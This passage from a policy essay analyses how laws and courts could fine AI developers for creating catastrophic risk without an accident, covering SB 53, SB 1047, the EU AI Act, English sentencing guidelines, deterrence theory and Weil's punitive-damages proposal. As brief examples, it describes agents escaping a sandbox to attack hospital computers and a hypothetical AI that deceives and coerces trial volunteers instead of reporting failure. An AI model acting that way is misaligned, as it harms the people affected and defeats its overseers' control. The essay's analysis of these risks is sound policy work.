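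This power resembles the exception for imminent catastrophic risk in the 2024 letter, so it was less of a reversal than it might seem. Amodei's later proposals are a bigger change. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that on 30 November he published an essay setting out five principles for AI legislation and warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. In a post on X a week later, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), he listed measures Anthropic would support: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors, and powers to hold back models on safety grounds. Amodei also admitted that the October draft's limits on state laws had been too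 broad, and said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum.

In 2024 Anthropic wanted companies to decide what their own safety protocols contained, but it now accepts that the state should require some of the most important steps. None of Amodei's five measures is a fine for creating unreasonable risk, though mandatory tests would presumably need penalties to enforce them. Waiting periods and blocked releases work earlier than a fine because they prevent the dangerous act. Shavell thinks prevention may be the best way to control a company that could cause great harm but has little money to lose.

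*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton notes that Republicans in Congress have done little to regulate AI. Democratic leaders, however, have called for legislation and will control both houses from January 2027.

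## How is the size of a penalty for risk set?

The $400 million fine in the containment example is the expected harm divided by the chance that the state finds out. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this kind of formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. No AI law sets its penalties this way.

In an ordinary injury case, a court can start from the victim's medical bills or ruined property. When nobody has been hurt, legislators need another starting point. In AI laws, they have used the developer's revenue, the cost of training the model, the number of violations, or a fixed maximum. Courts in England and Wales use a table that grades how serious the danger was.

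### A 40-day test

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue has spent $500 million on computing power to train a new model. Before releasing it, the company tests the model's hacking skills for 40 days in a sandbox that its engineers have warned is leaky. The company promised in its published safety framework that someone would watch such tests around the clock, but nobody reads the alerts at night. Agents running on the model could shut down hospital computers if they escaped, but none escapes and nobody is hurt.

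The laws differ on whether this test is a violation. Where it is, the maximum penalty could range from $2,500 to $2.5 billion, depending on the law and how a court counts violations.

### Fixed maximums

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The penalty clause covers the 40-day test only because the developer broke a promise in its own framework. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes.

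*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois copied those figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Once all three states' laws are fully in force, the states could together collect at most $3 million for a first violation, if each treated the test as a single violation.

Amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. New York's amendment cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The larger New York penalties would probably not have applied to the 40-day test, though, because the original ban covered deployment and not evaluation.

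A fixed maximum is easy to apply, and it lets a developer know the largest penalty it could face. But SB 53 sets the same maximum for a missing document as for a broken promise that endangers a city. Polinsky and Shavell explain that penalties should usually rise with the harm, so that someone who is going to break the law anyway has a reason to do it in a less harmful way. Under SB 53, a judge can impose larger penalties for more harmful violations only up to $1 million.

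The judge would also have to decide what "severity" means, since the clause doesn't define it. The developer would argue that a lapse with no consequences was mild, while the attorney general would argue that severity depends on what could have happened. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*, part of the state's antitrust law, has the same $1 million maximum but lists factors for the court to consider, including the seriousness, persistence, duration and wilfulness of the misconduct. If a judge used that list for SB 53, it would count against the developer, because the lapse lasted 40 days and the developer's engineers had warned about the sandbox.

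### A share of the training cost or of revenue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have capped a developer's penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later violation at 30%. If that computing power cost $500 million, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The bill valued computing power at average market prices, so a company that trained on its own cheaper chips would not have had a lower cap.

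The bill exempted reasonable evaluation from its ban on dangerous uses, but it also required a developer to make sure that its safety protocol was "implemented as written." Leaving the agents unwatched at night would probably have broken that rule. Because nobody was hurt, the state would have had to show an imminent risk or threat to public safety to collect a penalty. It would have had a fairly good case, since the agents were hacking in a leaky sandbox that nobody was watching.

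Training cost is easy to check from a company's records, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model for $150 million would have faced a maximum penalty of $15 million instead of $50 million.

The European Union bases the maximum fine on the developer's revenue. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million. The Commission's power to impose these fines took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

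The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than that. A start-up with €100 million in turnover could face a fine of 15% of it. The American state laws instead exempt companies with $500 million or less in revenue from their main penalties.

The EU Act may well not cover the 40-day test. Its definition of a general-purpose model, included in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The developer would rely on that exclusion. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and its argument would be stronger if the developer later released the same model in Europe.

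If the Act applies, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation when it sets the amount, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. Investigative steps such as a request for documents restart the five-year period, though normally the total cannot exceed ten years. These rules help the Commission penalize violations that hurt nobody, since they may take years to come to light.

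### Counting violations

Where a law sets a penalty "per violation", the total depends on what counts as a violation. SB 53 doesn't define the term. A judge could treat the 40-day test as one violation, for a maximum of $1 million, or as 40 violations, one for each night's broken promise, for a maximum of $40 million. New York's law is just as unclear. If each night were a separate violation and every one after the first counted as "subsequent", the maximum there would be $118 million. But the developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a penalty for an earlier one.

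California legislators have settled this question in other laws. The AI Transparency Act, on labelling AI-generated content, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation (*Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*). SB 53's penalty clause has no such rule, so a judge might infer that the legislature did not want one. *Financial Code section 5310* sets a basic maximum of $1 million but allows up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, capped at $5 million in total. Under that formula, the penalty for the 40-day test would be at most $5 million.

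The Unfair Competition Law, which California is using against OpenAI, sets a much smaller penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Hyundai*, an earlier case under the same law, describes the penalties as "mandatory" for each act of unfair competition. A judge who finds a violation must therefore impose a penalty, but can set it below $2,500. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the same design with a larger maximum of $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

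California courts usually count violations for misleading statements by the number of people who heard them. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court held that violations should be counted this way rather than by the number of false claims. If the developer's promise of constant monitoring misled one million Californian customers, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, more than under any other law considered here. If the state proved only that the test itself was unfair, a judge might count one violation, or one for each of the 40 days, for a maximum of $100,000.

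Per-person penalties work less well for danger. A California law on children's online services, reproduced by FindLaw, sets penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A court can try to count the children who used a service, but it could not count the patients endangered by the 40-day test, because nobody knows which hospitals the agents would have attacked.

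Legislators have mostly reserved explicit daily penalties for failures that are easy to date. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a whole year. That penalty would not apply to the 40-day test. The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would set a daily penalty of at least $1 million, an unusual use of a minimum. But the penalty is for deploying a system without taking part in federal testing, so it would not cover the company's internal test either.

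### How English courts put a price on risk

The Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015) tells courts in England and Wales how to set fines under the 1974 Act. The law sets no maximum fine. The guideline doesn't require proof of actual harm, because "The offence is in creating a risk of harm."

The court first decides how culpable the organization was. Culpability is very high if the organization broke the law deliberately or flagrantly, and high if it fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring employees' concerns. Culpability is medium if the organization had safety systems but did not follow them well enough, and low if the failings were minor and isolated.

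The court then grades the danger by combining the worst injury the offence risked with the likelihood of that injury. A high likelihood of death puts the offence in harm category 1, a medium likelihood in category 2 and a low likelihood in category 3. Risks of less serious injury start in lower categories. If the offence endangered many people, or was a significant cause of actual harm, the court must consider moving up a category or moving well up within the category's range.

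Finally, the court looks up a starting point for an organization of that size. These are the figures for "large" organizations, with a turnover of £50 million or more, with the usual range in brackets:

| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Harm category 2 | Harm category 3 | Harm category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4m (£2.6m–£10m) | £2m (£1m–£5.25m) | £1m (£500,000–£2.7m) | £500,000 (£240,000–£1.3m) |
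| High | £2.4m (£1.5m–£6m) | £1.1m (£550,000–£2.9m) | £540,000 (£250,000–£1.45m) | £240,000 (£120,000–£700,000) |
| Medium | £1.3m (£800,000–£3.25m) | £600,000 (£300,000–£1.5m) | £300,000 (£130,000–£750,000) | £130,000 (£50,000–£350,000) |
| Low | £300,000 (£180,000–£700,000) | £100,000 (£35,000–£250,000) | £35,000 (£10,000–£140,000) | £10,000 (£3,000–£60,000) |

If the developer ran the 40-day test in England, the 1974 Act could cover it, because an attack on hospital computers could kill patients. The company ignored its engineers' warnings, so its culpability is probably high. A low likelihood of death gives harm category 3, and the number of patients at risk could raise that to category 2. The starting point for the fine would then be £1.1 million, or £54,000 for a business with a turnover of £2 million or less.

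The court next adjusts the fine for other facts. Previous convictions, cutting costs at the expense of safety, hiding the offence and obstructing justice raise it. Reporting the offence, fixing the problem voluntarily and cooperating unusually well with investigators lower it. A guilty plea earns a further reduction.

The court should also normally add any measurable profit or saving from the offence, so that breaking the law is not cheaper than obeying it. If the developer saved £20 million by not building a better sandbox, this would raise the fine from £1.1 million to £21.1 million. American enforcers can seek such gains too. California has demanded that OpenAI give up its profits from risky practices, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost. If a test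 hurt nobody, there are no losses to restore, so the developer's saving may be the only actual sum of money in the case.

The table is poorly suited to catastrophes. Death is the worst outcome it lists, so a risk to one worker and a risk to a whole city get the same grade for seriousness. The number of people in danger may then move the offence up by only one category. Likelihood also counts for less than it would in an expected-harm calculation. For a highly culpable large organization, the starting point is £2.4 million for a high likelihood of death and £540,000 for a low one. The first figure is less than five times the second, though the probabilities might differ by a factor of a hundred.

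A frontier developer would also be far too big for the table. One with $30 billion in revenue has hundreds of times the turnover at which the "large" band begins. The original guideline said it "may be necessary" to go outside the ranges for such companies. Since an amendment in June 2025, courts *should* consider doing so. Lawyers disagree about how much this will change. Osborne Clarke's *Health and safety* (2025) expects a minimal effect, while a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Very large organisations’ face higher fines under Sentencing Council guidance* thinks starting points could rise significantly. The guideline gives no formula for scaling up fines. In the British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines significantly increase*, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland is quoted warning that fines would continue to vary wildly without clearer guidance.

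The table below sets out what the developer could owe for the 40-day test under each scheme.

| Scheme | Does it cover the test? | Maximum for one violation | Other possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, because the developer broke its own framework | $1 million | $40 million if each day counts |
| New York and Illinois, once in force | Yes, for the same reason | $1 million in each state | $3 million for a later violation; $118 million if each day counts |
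| RAISE Act, as first signed | Probably not | $10 million | $30 million for a later violation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, but with a penalty only if the danger was imminent | $50 million | $150 million for a later violation |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful before release | $900 million | None |
| Unfair Competition Law | Probably, as an unfair or misleading practice | $2,500 | $100,000 if each day counts; $2.5 billion if it misled a million customers |
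| Daily penalty for not filing a disclosure statement | No | $1,000 a day | None |
| English sentencing guideline | Yes, if the test was in England and endangered health | No maximum; starting point of about £1.1 million | More for a very large company, plus any savings |

### Can a fine be excessive when nothing happened?

The US Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines," and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this limit binds the states. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, though taking the money abroad was otherwise legal. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the court refused, partly because his failure to report it had done little harm.

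A developer facing a large penalty for a broken promise or a missing report would certainly cite that case. The state could reply with *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the plaintiffs' actual damages were only $19,000. The lead opinion relied partly on the harm that the company's scheme would have caused if it had succeeded, and gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a pair of glasses. *TXO* concerned damages in a private lawsuit and a different part of the Constitution, but its reasoning suits a penalty for risk. The state would still need evidence of what could have happened, because a judge is unlikely to accept a huge fine for the 40-day test based on a catastrophe that the attorney general has only imagined.

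In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), a case about a $14.8 million penalty for giving away cigarettes at public events, California's Supreme Court listed four considerations: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. Ability to pay would do little to help the developer with $30 billion in revenue. The appeals court that upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson also rejected the company's argument that the sum was excessive.

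The comparison with similar statutes would help the developer more. If the state asked for $2.5 billion under the Unfair Competition Law, the developer could point out that the legislature had considered this kind of lapse in SB 53 and set a maximum of $1 million. That low maximum may have made it harder for the state to win a large penalty under an older law.

Judges generally defer to legislatures on the size of penalties, so the Eighth Amendment probably allows penalties far above $1 million. SB 1047's $50 million penalty would have been harder to defend for an uneventful test, but the bill's requirement of imminent danger would have helped the state's case. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101.

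## Can a capped penalty deter a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue?

American courts might accept penalties far above $1 million, but no fine could match the loss from the worst AI accidents that people fear. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

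A fine can still prevent an accident by making the careless choice unprofitable, which may take far less money than covering the loss. But a $1 million maximum is often too low even for that.

### When the courts, the victims or the company are gone

Liability for harm works only if somebody can sue afterwards and the defendant can still pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that "no lawsuit can be brought after human extinction." In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls such harms "practically non-compensable". He includes disasters that stop the legal system from working and those that bankrupt the developer while the courts still function, such as an accident that kills a million people. At $10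 million per life, a developer with $20 billion in assets could pay for at most 2,000 deaths.

Current proposals have this problem too. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. The bill would give a rich developer a strong reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but almost no extra reason to prevent one that left nobody alive to sue.

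A fine for creating the risk can still work when a catastrophe would leave nobody to sue, because the state can impose it on developers whose risky actions happened to cause no harm. If a careless test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying civilization, then in the other 999 cases the courts are open, the company is solvent, and the state can penalize it for taking the risk.

### Prices and sanctions

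How large that fine has to be depends on the distinction between a price and a sanction, which the legal economist Robert Cooter drew in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what someone pays for doing something the law permits, such as a charge for each tonne of pollution, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids.

A price has to be accurate, because factories will pollute too much if the charge for pollution is half the harm it causes, and too little if it is double. A sanction can be less accurate because it creates a sudden jump in cost at the legal line. A driver just below the 0.08% blood alcohol limit faces no penalty under that rule, while one just over it faces the full penalty. Most people obey the law as long as the penalty is clearly worse than the inconvenience of complying. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of Cooter's article in the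 magazine *Regulation*, says that a typical sanction is "more than adequate to deter most actors," so moderate changes in its size have little effect on behaviour.

Cooter treats strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. A duty not to create unreasonable risk is also a sanction in his sense, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The developer will compare the expected fine with what it would gain by breaking the standard. If it keeps that gain even when it is caught, the condition for deterrence is:

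detection probability × fine > gain from breaking the standard

The size of the catastrophe is not part of this condition. It affects which precautions the law should require, but once the law requires them, the fine only has to make skipping them unprofitable.

Suppose a developer could remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction by spending $50 million on containment. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the state had a 25% chance of detecting the risk, it would have to set the fine at $320 billion to make the developer pay for the expected harm. A fine of just over $200 million would be enough to enforce a rule requiring the containment.

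Under a rule based on fault, a fine larger than the harm will not discourage desirable conduct if courts make no mistakes, because careful people never pay it (Shavell, 2003, *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*). When courts do make mistakes, large fines can push developers to take wasteful precautions or abandon useful work.

### What a capped fine can deter

If the detection probability is 25%, SB 53's $1 million cap limits the expected fine to $250,000, so it deters only violations that gain the developer less than that. To avoid that fine, a company might pay someone to watch a dangerous test at night, but it would not spend $50 million on containment.

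Releasing a model before a competitor can be worth much more. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its latest annual revenue, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). They were paying for a share of a future market. If an early release raised the value of such a company by 2%, its shareholders would gain $6 billion. Suppose a developer could gain $5 billion by violating the standard of care to release first. If the chance of detection were 25%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the release.

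| Gain from breaking the standard | Fine needed at 10% detection | At 25% detection | At 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (nobody watches a test at night) | Over $1 million | Over $400,000 | Over $111,000 |
| $50 million (no better containment) | Over $500 million | Over $200 million | Over $56 million |
| $5 billion (releasing first) | Over $50 billion | Over $20 billion | Over $5.6 billion |

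For a company with $30 billion in revenue, none of the caps discussed so far comes close to the figures in the last row. If a violation has a 25% chance of being detected, the EU's maximum fine of $900 million deters only violations worth less than $225 million to the company. SB 1047's $50 million cap for a first violation would have deterred only those worth less than $12.5 million. A company would need about $670 billion in annual turnover for the EU's 3% cap to reach $20 billion.

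A public release is much easier to notice than an internal test, so the detection probability may be above 25%. But detection here includes proving the violation, and everyone may know that a model is on the market without knowing that its developer ignored a test result. Even if detection were certain, the $1 million cap would not deter the developer, because it would pay $1 million to make $5 billion.

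Taking away the developer's profits is a weak deterrent on its own. If the state always caught the violation and took back exactly the $5 billion profit, the developer would break even. Shavell notes that such a penalty "only barely" deters and is unusually vulnerable to error. In his example, an act earns $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and has a reason to do it again. Imperfect detection weakens deterrence much further. If the state catches only 25% of violations, a developer that gives up the $5 billion whenever it is caught still makes $3.75 billion on average. To deter it, the state would have to take the profit and add a fine of more than $15 billion.

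A developer that is caught may lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, engineers may resign, and investors may sell. If a company worth $300 billion loses 7% of its value, its shareholders lose more than $20 billion. A small fine that exposed a serious lapse could therefore deter more than the amount alone would. But Trout is sceptical about relying on the market for this. Customers punish failures that hurt them, such as false answers and unreliable code, but safeguards against a rare catastrophe seldom make a product more attractive.

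### What if the standard is too low?

A large fine cannot make up for a weak legal standard. Cooter's theory implies that once a penalty is big enough to make nearly everyone obey, raising it further changes little, while moving the standard changes what everyone does. Legislators and judges therefore have to set the standard correctly.

Suppose every developer uses a sandbox that stops only half of attempted escapes, and a court accepts this as reasonable because it is normal in the industry. A $20 billion fine would keep developers from using anything worse but give them no reason to build anything better. Trout argues that negligence law carries this danger because courts tend to compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. SB 53 goes further by letting a company write most of its own standard.

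Even a good standard leaves some risk that careful developers don't pay for, and that risk adds up across models. If reasonable precautions reduce the chance of extinction to one in a million for each model, and developers release 100 such models, the total chance is about one in 10,000. To limit the number of careful launches, the state would have to tax them, cap them or make the standard cover the decision to launch.

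A stricter standard also needs a bigger fine, because obeying it costs more. A cap of $1 million may be enough if reasonable care means watching a test at night, but a company that must hold a model back for six months while a rival takes the market could gain $5 billion by disobeying. If a legislature combines a demanding duty with a low cap, companies will probably take the cheap precautions and skip the expensive ones.

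Cooter suggests that officials use a sanction when they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price when they can measure the harm but don't know the right level of the activity. With AI catastrophes, officials can't measure the expected harm with any precision and know only some of the right precautions, so his test supports sanctions only for failing to take those precautions.

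### Weil's proposal to punish the near miss

Weil would rather make developers pay for the risk through lawsuits over accidents small enough for someone to survive and sue. If such an accident shows that a much larger one could have happened, the jury would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil calls this "pulling forward" liability for a disaster that courts could never deal with afterwards.

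Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people instead of reporting the problem. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries show that the system would harm people to reach its goal, and the public was lucky to learn this from a drug trial rather than from a larger disaster.

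Each patient's share of the punitive damages would be:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters that no court could compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it at the time. *CP* is the patient's compensation, and *CT* is the total expected compensation for everyone. *EP* measures how much the risk of such disasters falls when the developer takes precautions against this patient's injury. *EP* is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves the risk of disaster. *EA* is the average of this measure across all injuries.

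Suppose the drug-trial system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, so *N* is $80 billion. If one patient's compensation is $1 million out of a total of $100 million, and her injury is as closely connected to the larger risk as the other injuries are, her punitive damages are $800 million. If it is only half as closely connected, they are $400 million. Adjusting for this connection discourages a developer from fixing only the visible problem, because a company that prevented most of the injuries but left the larger danger in place would owe less compensation but the same punitive damages.

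The proposal has the advantages of strict liability and extends them to disasters whose victims no court could compensate. Weil told AXRP that he wants a developer to be as cautious as it would be if it owned the world and stood to lose all of it. He also argues that juries don't need to be precise, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction.

But an expert who put the chance of extinction at one in a billion instead of one in a million would reduce the total from $80 billion to $80 million, and neither side could easily prove the other wrong. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and then how likely it is to do so. Such tests can expose a dangerous ability, but they are far from precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

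The developer's assets also limit punitive damages. A company with $20 billion could not pay $80 billion in damages, so it would pay the full price only for an extinction risk of up to one in four million. Deterrence also depends on the company expecting the small accident to happen. If only one such system in ten injured anyone before causing a catastrophe, the damages would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

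In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the scheme would fail for a catastrophic risk that is unlikely to produce "warning shots", because developers would have too little reason to reduce it. The Hugging Face attack suggests that at least some dangers produce such warnings. Under Weil's proposal, Hugging Face could argue in a lawsuit that agents able to break into another company might have done far worse.

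Damages would probably be hard to collect on that argument under existing law. Weil explains that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on an injury nobody suffered. The Constitution also limits their size. *TXO* allowed an award of more than 500 times the plaintiff's loss, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. The patient's award in the example is 800 times her loss. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts, and he was still promoting the plan at Harvard College in February 2026.

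### Would an insurer be more careful?

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A company could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. This requirement wouldn't depend on a warning accident happening first, and it would give part of the decision to insurers, whose profits depend on assessing potential losses.

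But an insurer worries only about losses it might have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability behind it. An insurer also loses no more than its policy limit. Weil put the largest available policies at around $10 billion, while Trout thinks a company could get at most $20 billion by combining several. Extinction would cost the insurer nothing beyond that, because nobody would make a claim.

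Few insurers seem eager to sell even this much cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The Institute for Law & AI warns that insurers will probably never see enough catastrophic incidents to learn which precautions work.

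Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, still thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could help. He would limit it to catastrophic risks and a few major developers, and preferably have them jointly own a single insurer, which would give them a reason to inspect one another. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since that would barely change the incentives. His case rests on the hope that precautions against a $20 billion accident also reduce the risk of far worse ones. That is plausible for containment and monitoring, but less so for a danger that can't be detected until it is too late.

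### Executives and permission to operate

If a violation has a 25% chance of being detected, it may take a $20 billion fine to deter a company that would gain $5 billion from a risky release. The person who approves the release gains much less. A personal fine of just over $4 million would be enough to deter an executive who expects a $1 million bonus. A founder who owns 1% of the company would gain $50 million, so the fine would have to be more than $200 million.

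A company might reimburse an executive for a fine, or pay her more to take the job, but it can't serve a prison sentence for her. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines to exhaust an offender's wealth before turning to prison, because prison burdens society as well as the prisoner. They add that a rule based on fault can reduce this burden, since people who respond to the threat by acting responsibly never go to prison.

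Some laws already hold executives personally liable for safety failures even when no accident has occurred. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a national supermarket chain's president, who had the authority to prevent a rodent infestation in one of its food warehouses and failed to do so. The government did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill. Park was fined only $250. Section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act allows courts to convict directors as well as the company if the directors consented to its offence or contributed to it through neglect. By contrast, the main penalties in the Californian, New York and Illinois AI laws apply to the developer itself.

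Executives threatened with punishment might avoid learning about problems or discourage engineers from writing them down, especially if the law punishes them only for problems they knew about. Careful people might also refuse to run a safety team, leaving the job to less careful people.

The state could instead threaten the company's permission to operate. Unlike a fixed fine, a suspension costs a larger company more. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would lose $20 billion of it in an eight-month suspension, though it would also save some running costs. A suspension can also remove the reason for the violation. A developer that releases a model early to gain a lead over its rivals would probably lose that lead during eight months off the market.

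In nuclear power, for example, federal regulators can revoke a plant's licence, and Trout argues that this threat supports the industry's own system of inspections and peer pressure. He describes how the industry's safety institute once forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the regulator. This would have been harder if the regulator had lacked the power to close the plant.

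The United States has no comparable operating licence for frontier AI. Even if it did, officials might hesitate to suspend a company whose models run hospitals, banks or military systems. A developer that expected them to back down would discount the threat, just as it discounts a fine it doesn't expect to pay. It might also move its work abroad, although it would still want access to American customers.

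### Isn't a developer already afraid of dying?

Human extinction would kill the developer's executives and their families too. Some people conclude that the worst risks need no extra penalty, because nobody would knowingly take them.

In the AXRP interview, Weil replies that an executive does not feel her own death as strongly as the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilization. For example, if she values her own life at $10 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of dying is worth $10 to her. At the same value per life, avoiding that chance for everyone alive is worth $80 billion. She might accept even a 1% chance of dying, which she would value at only $100,000, for a large enough bonus. Most people don't put a price on their lives this coldly, but they do accept small risks of death for ordinary reasons, such as getting to work.

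Competition weakens the fear further. If an executive expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month, she gives up billions of dollars by holding hers back and delays the danger by only a few weeks. She may even think the world is safer if her company builds such a model first. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, and Anthropic has gone on building more powerful models. A fine changes this calculation if it also applies to the rival, but it does much less if the rival is in a country that won't enforce it.

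Developers can also be wrong about the danger. Trout notes that start-up founders tend to be optimistic and that the race favours whoever underestimates the risk most. Suppose five developers independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. There is a 41% chance that at least one releases it, even if all five have good intentions.

A fine for breaking a safety rule can influence an executive who thinks a catastrophe is impossible, even though the risk of her own death, the threat of later lawsuits, and the argument that eight billion lives are at stake will not. She may doubt that the rule makes anyone safer, as long as she believes that the state will probably catch her breaking it and that the fine will be more than her company gains by doing so.

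## What must be proved to show unreasonable risk without an accident?

A fine can deter a developer only if the developer expects the state to prove its case. An accident makes that easier, because the injuries show that the danger was real and investigators can often work out which precaution would have prevented them. Without an accident, the state has to show how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been, and what the developer could have done about it.

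### The Hand formula

The usual way of weighing those three things comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose and later made up a story to explain his absence.

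In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if:

B < P × L

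Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours because the harbour was crowded, the January days were short, and the war had crews constantly moving barges in a hurry. The formula suits pre-harm enforcement because *P* is the probability before anyone knows whether the barge will sink.

The developer could have removed the chance of a $100 billion accident by spending $50 million on containment. If the chance was one in a thousand, as the state's expert believes, the expected harm was $100 million, twice the cost of containment, and skipping containment was unreasonable. But if the chance was one in a million, as the developer's expert believes, the expected harm was only $100,000, and containment would have cost 500 times that.

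Neither expert can point to a record of past catastrophes. A judge who trusted them equally and averaged their estimates would get odds of about one in 2,000 and an expected harm of $50.05 million. The developer would lose by $50,000, far less than the error in either estimate.

The state can often avoid this argument by choosing its precaution carefully. It only has to prove that *P* is greater than *B* ÷ *L*, not the exact value of *P*. The table assumes that each precaution would have removed the whole risk of the $100 billion accident.

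| Precaution skipped | Cost | Skipping it is unreasonable if the chance exceeds | Verdict at one in a thousand | Verdict at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a known hole in the sandbox | $10,000 | One in 10 million | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |
| Better containment | $50 million | One in 2,000 | Unreasonable | Reasonable |
| Holding the model back for six months | $5 billion | One in 20 | Reasonable | Reasonable |

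The experts' disagreement matters only in the middle row. A case about a cheap precaution is therefore much easier to prove than one about an expensive precaution, even if the danger is the same.

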